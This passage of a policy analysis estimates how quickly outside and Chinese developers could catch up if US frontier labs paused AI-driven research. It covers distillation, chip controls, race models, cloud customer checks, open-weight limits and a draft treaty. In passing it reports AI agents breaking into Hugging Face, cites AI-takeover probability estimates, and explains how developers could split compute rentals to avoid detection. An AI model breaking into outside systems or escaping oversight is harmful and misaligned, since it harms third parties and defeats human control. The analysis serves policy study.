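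The 15% cap would put a lab in a position closer to an outsider's, because it reduces the computing power available for capabilities research. In Dean and Larsen's example, that share would fall from 64% of the lab's computing power to 15%. The lab would have less than a quarter of its former research compute and, at λ = 0.5, would work at 48% of its former pace. But 15% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would be about 260,000 H100-equivalents, six times as many as the outside group with 5% has. The lab would also keep its private code and its best models. Under a cap, the leading lab would stay ahead of nearly every exempt developer and the gap would grow, so outsiders would have time to catch up only if the pause were a full stop.

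### When would outsiders catch up?

If the labs stop completely, an outsider's lag shrinks by whatever progress it makes. The time to close it is:

months to catch up = lag in months ÷ outsider's pace as a share of the frontier's former pace

A developer six months behind and moving at 40% of the former frontier pace catches up with the paused labs in 15 months. The table's lags cover most of those measured for open-weight models and include some allowance for the labs' unreleased models.

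| Lag when the pause starts | At 7% of the former pace | At 22% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42 months | 13 months | 7.5 months |
| 6 months | 85 months | 27 months | 15 months |
| 9 months | 127 months | 40 months | 22.5 months |

At λ = 0.5, a pace of 40% takes 16% of a leading lab's research compute, or about 139,000 H100-equivalents. Renting that many at $2.74 an hour would cost $3.3 billion a year. The 43,500 needed for a pace of 22% would cost just over $1 billion. Spending either amount would meet the size test in Anthropic's proposed definition but not California's, which counts only revenue. The choice of definition could therefore decide whether any new American company could catch up within a few years.

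Once an outsider catches up with the paused labs, the best model in the world starts improving again, at the outsider's pace. Progress would still be slower than without a pause. Over three years, the developer in the example would spend 15 months catching up and the other 21 months moving the frontier forward at 40% of the old pace. The best model would gain about 8 months' worth of progress at the old rate, compared with 36 months without a pause. The outsider might also speed up after catching up, because it would attract the money and staff that used to go to the labs.

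Outsiders could catch up sooner if they kept adding chips. Suppose the group with 5% triples its research compute every year, as the world's stock of AI computing power did in 2025. With λ and β both at 0.5, its pace rises from 22% to 39% after a year, and it closes a six-month lag in about 17 months rather than 27. This growth would matter little in a pause of a few months, but in a two-year pause it could determine whether the labs still had the best models when they resumed.

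However, these calculations count only efficiency gains as progress, and training runs have also been getting four to five times larger each year. If efficiency triples annually and training compute grows 4.5-fold, efficiency accounts for about 42% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. A group that improved its methods at 22% of the frontier pace but never increased the size of its training runs would therefore improve its models at about 9% of the former pace. Starting from a downloaded model would spare the group the original training run, but further improvements would still need more training.

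The catch-up times also assume that the labs do no research at all, but under a ban on AI-driven research alone, their staff could go back to working by hand. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is making the company's progress about 1.7 times faster. Without that help, Anthropic would still move at about 59% of its current pace, though engineers who have stopped writing their own code might be slower at first. Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, because the company also gave its researchers more computing power. If so, Anthropic would lose even less by going back to human work.

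An outsider at 40% would then fall about two months further behind each year. Outsiders could close the gap only if the pause also stopped the labs' human research. AI Futures' strictest option would largely do this by denying the labs chips for training and experiments.

The stakes are highest if the labs are close to automating their research completely. Lifland and colleagues now all expect an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slow down. If a full stop began when the leading lab was a year from building such an AI, an outsider six months behind the lab would be 18 months away at the frontier's former pace. The outsider would need nearly four years at 40% of that pace, almost seven years at 22%, and about 21 years at 7%.

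## Would rivals abroad speed up or slow down if US labs paused?

The foreign developers best placed to catch up with paused American labs are in China, where several companies already train large models from scratch. A pause could make them try harder, because they would have a chance to take the lead. It could also make their work more difficult, because they learn a great deal from the American labs. Chinese developers would therefore probably maintain or increase their effort, but improve their models more slowly than they do now. They could still reach the paused labs' level in about a year.

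### Why rivals might speed up

A paused lab would keep selling the same model, so customers who wanted a better one would eventually buy it from someone else. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would help China, and sides with President Trump, who treats AI as a contest that someone will win.

Some researchers might also move abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Pay is probably one reason, since a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A long pause would remove another reason, the chance to work on the best models. But a researcher who wanted to keep working on new models could join an exempt American company instead.

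Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes a coordinated slowdown of American AI. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he thinks each company should make sure its own technology is safe. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he accepts a company might pause over a safety concern, but expects customer demand to push companies towards safety. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, describes his position as similar to that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

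Market pressure gives a lab much less reason to protect outsiders than to protect customers, who punish products that harm them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was an outsider.

In July, Mark Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that an American ban on Chinese models was "not an effective solution" (Constantin, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*). Anthropic also opposes a ban. If these models stayed legal during a pause, American customers could switch as soon as a Chinese model surpassed the paused labs' best, and their money would help pay for the next Chinese model.

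### What Chinese officials and advisers have said

China's commerce ministry answered Amodei's September essay within days. Stan (2026) describes the reply in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* and notes that, besides a slowdown, the essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The ministry was responding to both the slowdown and the tighter restrictions, so its reply is weak evidence of how China would treat a pause alone.

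China's foreign ministry saw no reason for a pause and promised to continue open and inclusive AI development, according to Darth Sahara (2026), *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (in Russian).

Chinese advisers gave a fuller answer on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong that Tsinghua University co-hosted. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays their remarks from the South China Morning Post. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with safety requirements as strict as those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua was more cautious and warned that leading companies might not know in advance when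 a model would exceed the limits they had set for it.

Gao allowed one exception, saying restrictions could apply to systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives without human involvement. An AI that built its own successor might well fit that description. The advisers may therefore be less opposed to limits on AI-driven AI research than they appear from the headlines, though none of them was announcing government policy.

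Nearly all of these statements are refusals to slow down. If Chinese companies carried on as planned, their work would be baseline outside research and the leakage rate abroad would be zero. The only prominent figure who called for more speed was Eric Xu, the chairman of Huawei. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, Xu said that Chinese labs cannot yet perceive the risks American labs report and should build faster. Huawei makes AI chips, so it would profit if those labs built faster.

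AI Futures thinks China might instead follow an American pause, because China also wants AI development to be safe. The September and December statements count against this, but Chinese officials have so far had only essays to respond to. An enforced American pause would require more sacrifice than an essay and be a more credible signal.

### What followers copy

Chinese companies learn from American labs by studying their publications, training on their models' answers and, possibly, stealing their secrets. A pause would gradually leave them less to learn in each of these ways.

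Even a vague publication can be useful, because it shows that something works. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. A lab that stopped its research would provide no more such demonstrations.

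Distillation transfers abilities more directly. A company sends many prompts to a stronger model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. This takes little data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, takes around 4 billion tokens, and reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. That many tokens would cost $1 million at $10 per million, the hosted price of Kimi K3.1 Pro's output.

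In a July statement about open-weight models, Amodei set out Anthropic's position that distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow, because it needs much less computing power than training from scratch. He argues that it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or past it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a crackdown, since it competes with these companies and has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. But Epoch AI reaches a similar view from scattered public evidence. It guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed by a factor of several, though probably not by the factor of ten needed to offset the leading labs' advantage.

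DeepSeek's distilled models illustrate the limit. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Both students were smaller than R1, so the results do not show that a student of R1's size would also fall short. A follower can go further by adding reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, but it must then build the practice tasks and supply the chips itself.

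Theft has no such limit, because a company that stole a model's weights would have the model itself. AI Futures says American labs are far from secure against a foreign state. It argues that racing ahead could give China superhuman AI soon after an American lab built it, while a lab that slowed down to improve its security might have a larger lead. That argument depends on labs using the time for security. Amodei says Anthropic's current delay is partly for security work, and Faisal says the company has been fixing more than 18,000 internal security issues.

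American labs can also adopt whatever Chinese companies publish. DeepSeek, for example, developed a more efficient way for models to handle long texts and a widely used form of reinforcement learning. If a Chinese competitor passed the American labs during a pause and released its weights and methods, that would help the labs catch up afterward.

Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that if the share is large, slowing American models alone might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. That figure would be useful because the effect of a US pause on progress abroad depends on it.

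### Copying towards a frozen frontier

Copying can bring a follower up to a leader that has stopped, but only the follower's own research can take it further. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a Chinese developer has been moving as fast as the frontier while staying a fixed number of months behind. Its own research provides a share *a* of that pace and copying provides the rest. Suppose also that copying contributes less as the gap closes, in proportion to what is left to copy. If the leader stops, the time the follower takes to reach it is

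months to reach the frontier = lag × ln(1/*a*) / (1 − *a*)

With a six-month lag, this gives:

| Share of the follower's pace from its own research | Months to reach the frozen frontier | Progress beyond it after two years, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 2 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 |
| 80% | 7 | 14 |

In every row, the follower slows down. It keeps its former pace at the start of the pause because it can still copy the leader's existing work. Once it catches up, it can advance only through its own research. Over the two years it makes 8, 14 or 20 months' worth of progress, compared with 24 if the leader had kept going. Measured by progress rather than effort, leakage to this developer would be negative.

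The share of a follower's progress that comes from copying has a modest effect on when it catches up and a very large effect on how fast it improves afterward. A developer that had relied mostly on copying would almost stall once it reached the frontier, while one that did most of its own research would keep improving quickly.

AI Futures estimates that China is four to eight months behind in raw capability and would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. For a six-month lag, that matches the first row. Parrack gives a reason to expect faster progress. He estimates that a leading American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese lab because it has about 3.5 times the computing power. The Chinese lab's own research would then run at 53% of the American pace, close to the middle row. Both estimates are informed guesses, and the calculation leaves out any chips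 the Chinese developer adds and any help from better agents.

The paused labs could also affect how quickly followers catch up. If they released models they had been keeping for internal use, followers would have new models to distil for several more months. If they sold much more access to existing models, as some versions of a pause would require, large-scale distillation might be harder to spot among the extra customers.

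### What one lab's restraint does to its rivals

Copying affects what rivals can do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models their incentives. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for capabilities research. Each always uses 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers. The model covers the period from when AI can automate software engineering for AI research to when it surpasses human experts in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed, with half of all computing power going to capabilities research.

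Three things determine each lab's choice:

- A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. At full speed its probability is 75%, a figure Gan takes from AI Futures' worked example. More time lets safety knowledge build up and lowers the danger.
- A commercial prize goes to one lab, and finishing early improves the odds. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.
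- Money later is worth less than money now, by 0.25% a month.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the hazard by at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. With Gan's numbers, this comes to 0.083. If one rule bound all three labs, delay would be worthwhile at a reduction of 0.0025, because no lab would fall behind the others and together they would take the whole danger into account. Under that rule, they would spend 0.06% of their computing power on capabilities research, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

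Gan then holds one lab at 0.06% and lets the others respond. They cut their research share from 50% to 35%, which delays them by only about two months according to the model's equations. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

The two rivals slow down a little because, with the restrained lab almost out of the race, each already has nearly an even chance of the prize. Each therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe, and another month's head start raises its total expected payoff by a smaller percentage. In Gan's equations, the reduction in hazard needed for them to accept a month's delay falls from 0.083 to about 0.075. They don't slow down much because they are still racing each other, and the restrained lab's caution doesn't make their own work safer.

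When one of three evenly matched labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has without winning, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so a small change in its assumed value could tip the response either way.

The model includes only American labs, so it should be applied to China with care. It assumes that all labs start at the same level and keep their findings private, so rivals don't lose anything they could have copied when a leader stops. It also assumes that every lab fears the catastrophe equally. A Chinese company that shared Eric Xu's view of the risks would see little benefit in delay, and its supply of chips would probably limit it more than caution would. Still, the result gives a reason to expect continued effort abroad, because China has several competing developers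 that would still be racing each other if every American lab stopped.

More surprisingly, Gan finds that if every lab published all its capabilities findings at once, the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No lab could get ahead by doing more research, and each lab's work would advance everyone's models, so each would take account of all the danger its work created.

In practice, companies publish after a delay and keep some research private, which restores part of the incentive to race. Gan also warns that published findings reach foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out. If American labs published their remaining research during a pause while Chinese companies kept theirs private, the American labs would only give their rivals more to copy.

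### How far chips would hold China back

Anthropic's July statement argues that without American chips, China cannot build more powerful models than the United States because it makes too few chips of its own. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also calls the democracies' lead in computing power substantial. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that the gap in capabilities will narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production, but it is less sure about the longer run.

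This argument is weaker during a pause, because Chinese companies would no longer have to match American training runs that get larger every year. A lab using all of its 300,000 H100-equivalents could do 10²⁷ operations, about as many as it takes to train a current leading model, in a little over three months. In practice it would take longer because the lab also needs chips for experiments and customers, though better methods would reduce the number of operations required. Chip controls can therefore delay a Chinese lab from catching up with paused US labs, but they probably can't prevent it.

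Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to data centres abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

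A company lobbying against a rule may exaggerate the harm, and fewer releases might not mean half the progress, since each could contain more improvements. Still, the estimate suggests that rented chips matter a lot to the developer of the best open-weight model. If the estimate is right, the rule would also slow the American start-ups and universities that depend on Moonshot's models.

Enforcing the rule would matter more during a pause, and commercial pressure against it would grow. Stopping all research at the five largest American labs would free around 3 million H100-equivalents, on 2025 figures, while Chinese companies own at most 2 million. If Chinese companies could rent a tenth of the freed chips, their computing power would grow by at least 15%. Cloud companies with idle data centres would have a strong reason to seek Chinese customers or to press Washington for licences. The licensing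 rule blocks legal rentals but does not stop smuggling, which Amodei describes as rampant.

### China's own export controls

Beijing could also decide how much Chinese research reaches people outside China. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

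The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. K3.1 Pro's weights would therefore stay available, as they would in practice under any rule. New open-weight releases could probably continue too, but the licensing system would let the government hold one back.

These controls would do little to slow research inside China. They would mainly affect unpaused developers elsewhere, who would lose their best source of new agents if Beijing stopped approving releases. Beijing seems unlikely to do that while Chinese companies are behind, because free models win them users and influence. A Chinese company that had passed the paused American labs would have more to protect, and might stop releasing its models openly for commercial reasons alone. Epoch AI already saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving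 towards closed models.

### Could a US-only slowdown be enough?

Amodei and AI Futures agree that the United States has room to slow down somewhat and should not let China build the most powerful AI first. They disagree about how much time safety work needs.

In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without giving up the American lead. The plan includes chip controls to protect that lead. The last of its three steps is global coordination, as far as that proves possible.

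In an AI Futures reply to the November essay, Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small, though Amodei doesn't state this outright. Lifland argues that making them very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. In a worked example, AI Futures puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% at full speed and around 40% with strict domestic rules that keep the United States ahead of China, which is a large improvement but still not a very small risk.

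Amodei and Lifland also disagree about a full stop. Amodei rejects one, while Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American labs resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

The evidence on copying and chips supports part of each position. If the United States alone stopped completely, a Chinese developer would probably catch up in about a year. That is less than the "many years" AI Futures wants, and it would use up most of the time Amodei hopes to gain. Lifland's plan allows for this limit because its pause is meant to lead to an agreement.

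A slowdown could last longer than a pause. On Parrack's figures, an American lab could match a Chinese competitor's research speed with less than a third of its computing power, so it could use the rest for safety, security and customers without losing its lead. That holds only while export controls work and nobody steals the lab's models. A slowdown would also let the acceleration loop continue at roughly the pace of the fastest Chinese developer, and nobody yet knows whether that would be slow enough for safety research to keep up.

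## What could limit displacement, and what would each measure cost?

A government that pauses its frontier labs can either accept that other developers will catch up or try to stop them. Stopping them requires wider rules, which might cover anything from a few dozen more American companies to everyone in the world who owns more than 16 powerful chips. Wider rules also restrict more people who could never have overtaken a frontier lab.

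### Tie the pause to the best unpaused model

An indexed pause would last only while the labs' best models stayed more than a set distance ahead of the best model from anyone outside the pause. Once the gap shrank to that distance, the government would have to review the pause and could extend it to the developer that was catching up, loosen it or end it.

Suppose the best outside developer starts six months behind and moves at 40% of the labs' former pace. If the law schedules the review for when the gap narrows to two months, the review comes after 10 months (4 ÷ 0.4), five months before the outsider catches up. At 22% of the labs' former pace, it comes after 18 months. The two-month margin gives the labs some time to restart.

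This measure limits the harm that displacement can do, because a less cautious developer could not lead for long. It also makes displacement slightly less attractive, since an investor who backed a start-up to overtake the labs would know that the labs could restart before that happened. However, it leaves open every route by which research could move.

Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, says that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" and warns that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. They could catch up quickly. One commenter on *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal for lab employees to stop work together, expects the less trustworthy labs to be two to five months behind and concludes that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join.

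The gap is hard to measure. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 was 11 points wide, or about nine months of progress at the current rate, so a single score could trigger the review far too early or too late. An outside developer could also keep its best model secret. The paused labs would want an early review, so they would have less reason to stop rivals from distilling their models. Ending the pause automatically would therefore be a mistake, and a review would need several kinds of evidence.

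A stricter pause, one of the definitions listed in *AI breakout time*, would let trailing developers catch up to the leader but not pass it. It would work on American challengers, but a Chinese developer could ignore it.

An indexed pause would cause the labs to lose their lead, and the public would face a greater risk of catastrophe if the race resumed with more competitors. In Gan's model, three evenly matched labs put half their computing power into capabilities research. With four labs, that share rises to 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%.

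### Cover more developers

Lawmakers could instead lower the pause's size threshold to cover mid-sized labs, the American developers best able to carry on the paused labs' work. The table shows how fast a company just below various spending thresholds could progress. It assumes that the company spends its whole budget on H100s at $2.74 an hour and starts six months behind, and that returns to research match the middle estimate (λ = 0.5).

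| Yearly AI research spending at which the pause applies | H100s a company just below it could rent | Pace compared with a leading lab's | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 41,700 | 22% | 27 months |
| $100 million | 4,170 | 7% | 7 years |
| $10 million | 417 | 2% | 23 years |

Lowering the threshold from $1 billion to $100 million adds more than four years. Lowering it further adds time that a pause is unlikely to need and covers many more companies. However, ten such companies that pooled their results could move at up to 22%, so the lower threshold works best against developers that don't share their findings.

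The Institute for Progress, or IFP, an American think tank, has proposed five tests for choosing measures now, while the risks of automated AI research are still uncertain. A measure should:

1. target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear;
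4. avoid putting more cautious labs and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

A pause on mid-sized labs does fairly well on the first two tests if the labs can keep selling and applying their existing models. It fails the third because a company forced to stop its research would lose a great deal if the danger turned out to be small. Its effects on the fourth are mixed. It removes an advantage that exempt American companies would have over paused ones, but IFP warns that enforcement only at home may put American companies behind Chinese ones. Reporting duties do much better on the third test. Congress could start by requiring mid-sized labs to report on their AI-driven research, and pause them only if they approached the frontier.

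Inspection also costs more as a pause covers more organisations. IFP wants CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, to receive at least $84 million a year, and previously proposed a staff of 184, or about $460,000 per employee. At that rate, if a wider pause added 30 organisations and each needed five inspectors, the inspectors would cost about $68 million a year. One inspector for each of 3,000 start-ups would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

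Wider coverage would still leave universities, individuals and foreign developers outside the pause, and it seems to have no prominent backer in Washington. Amodei wants to leave challengers unconstrained, and Sacks thinks even the proposed thresholds go too far. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan describes, covers only the six companies that signed it on 29 September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

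### Make cloud companies check large customers

A company that rents 1,000 chips is much easier to find from its bills than from its published models. Governments could require cloud companies to verify who their large customers are, as banks must, and to report unusually large research workloads. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have made American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with hacking. A year later, President Trump revoked the order that had called for the training reports.

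A few companies own most of the chips available to rent, so the rule would need to bind relatively few firms. These companies can already see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. They can also tell something about the work without reading it, because training a model takes much faster connections between chips than running one does (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

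That difference would reveal a large training run, but AI-driven research consists mostly of agents and small experiments. A trial run on a single chip sends almost nothing to other chips, and thousands of such runs look much like ordinary business. A start-up could also divide this work among five companies, renting 200 chips from each, and lose little speed, whereas splitting one large training run that way would slow it badly. An agency would therefore have to add up each customer's rentals across all providers. If each provider reported only customers that spent over $100,000 a month with it, enough to rent about 50 H100s, a start-up with 1,000 chips could avoid being reported by spreading them across at least 20 providers. A university group with 30 chips would stay below the limit even with a single provider.

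Customer checks would miss chips that developers own. IFP recommends that BIS, which runs American export controls, track sales of US chips, and these records would help find clusters of developer-owned chips. Without sales records, smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Customer checks would also miss people who rent agents by the token, unless the rule covered companies that host models as well as those that rent out chips.

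Customers would bear much of the burden. A drug company might not want a government office to know when its computing doubled, and some foreign customers would move to providers outside American jurisdiction. Small companies that rent out computing would need to hire compliance staff, which Amazon already has. But data centres must already do part of this work, because the November rule on chips that serve Chinese companies requires them to know who their users are.

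The checks would make a wider pause enforceable, though they do not forbid any research. Even without a wider pause, they would show whether large rentals rose after the labs stopped.

### Restrict open-weight models

The US government considered restricting open-weight models in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. The options included sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The industry responded with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. The letter argues that closed models can also fail or be breached, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can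 find and fix flaws in models they can examine. It also defends distillation as a widely used technique.

OpenAI and Google signed after first holding back. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios reports that critics including Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. In Anthropic's statement, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and argues that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He would rather require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt the weaker models of start-ups and universities. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also let officials block a model's release, or discourage its developer from deploying it,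 if a catastrophe seemed likely enough.

The debate returned in November with a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The report, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that companies would need years to remove the models later. They propose barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

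None of these arguments is about displacement, and Amodei's is weaker when applied to it. Many of those doing AI research outside an American pause would be legitimate US businesses and universities, so most of them would obey a ban. But it would slow them only a little, because they could switch from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo, which was about 2.7 months further behind in early December. On the earlier assumptions (14 points of progress a year, and 9% more research effort for each point), switching would slow their research by about an eighth. A ban that also covered American models would slow them more, but they could still rent closed ones. Moonshot and Z.ai would continue their research as before.

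The chairs' proposals could even increase displacement. A start-up without federal contracts could keep using Chinese models, and a programme to build better American ones would give the start-up a second source of research agents.

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* offers a way to work out whom a restriction on release would slow. In the model, a developer has a powerful model and can keep it under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before the public, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with hardly any. If the developer withholds it, attackers and defenders look for substitutes, such as a foreign release, a stolen copy or a distilled model. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of *s* a year waits 1/*s* years on average. Counting later years for less, at a discount rate *d*, the share of time in which it has the capability is

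*s* / (*s* + *d*)

Commey's illustrative baseline sets *d* at 0.35 and *s* at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. With these values, attackers have the capability 73% of the time and defenders have it 67% of the time. Withholding gives attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

That does not make release the right choice, because release also helps casual attackers and is irreversible. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give defenders the model about 1.7 years before everyone else, and safeguarded release is nearly as good. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, safeguarded release is best in 44%, the defenders' head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. Controlled access is best in 8% of combinations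 with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. Commey concludes that the value of withholding a model depends on whose access it delays and what they would have done with the model.

The model is about misuse and defence, so applying it to research requires some extrapolation. Suppose a well-funded foreign lab would match a withheld AI model in three months on average, while a university group that relied on free releases would wait two years. After a year, withholding would have a 2% chance (e⁻⁴) of still delaying the lab and a 61% chance (e⁻⁰·⁵) of still delaying the university group. The restriction would mostly delay the group least able to reach the frontier, and some of the delayed work would be safety research.

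Limits on release also come too late for models that are already out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive, and the model can run without contacting Moonshot's servers. A government could make websites take the file down and fine companies that kept using it, but it could not search every drive. It has a better chance of controlling the dozens of expensive chips that such a model needs.

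### Agree international limits

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which is built around such chips. They think a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. The treaty would start with the United States and China and aim to include every country.

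| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval, inspectors on site and approved methods only |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

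Governments would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and bring them under monitoring. They would track new chips from the factory onwards and refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. Members would first sanction a country that kept working towards superintelligence, and could then disrupt its projects.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods and AI chips, new kinds of AI, and ways to train across scattered computers. An international body would decide whether each line of research is banned or allowed under supervision. To check compliance, inspectors could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

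Without the research bans, much AI-driven AI research could continue under the agreement, because a trial run with a 1-billion-parameter model takes only about an eightieth of the operations at which a run needs approval.

One objection to the cap on chips is that it is far too low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need almost 2,000 years to train a current leading model, even at the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume. Sixty-four would need about 500 years, so a higher cap would spare many universities and small companies from inspection at little apparent risk.

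One objection is that better methods will gradually weaken any cap. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and says that recent progress looks much faster. The table applies the threefold estimate to a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today. It overstates what rule-breakers could do, because a small cluster would not have enough memory to train the largest models.

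| Largest unmonitored cluster | Time to train the model today | Years until it takes one year, if efficiency triples annually | If it grows tenfold annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1,980 years | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| 64 H100s | 495 years | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 H100s | 32 years | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The cap would stop being effective within several years, as MIRI argues, but setting it at 16 chips instead of 64 would delay this by only about 15 months if efficiency triples each year. The research bans matter far more because, if they worked perfectly, efficiency would stop rising, and training a model to match today's leading ones would take decades even on 1,000 chips. The low cap is partly a backup in case the bans fail.

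A lower cap on cluster size also protects the training limit, because smaller clusters take longer to reach it. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, 64 would need six months, and 1,000 would need 12 days. But MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s, so a lower cap would be harder to enforce.

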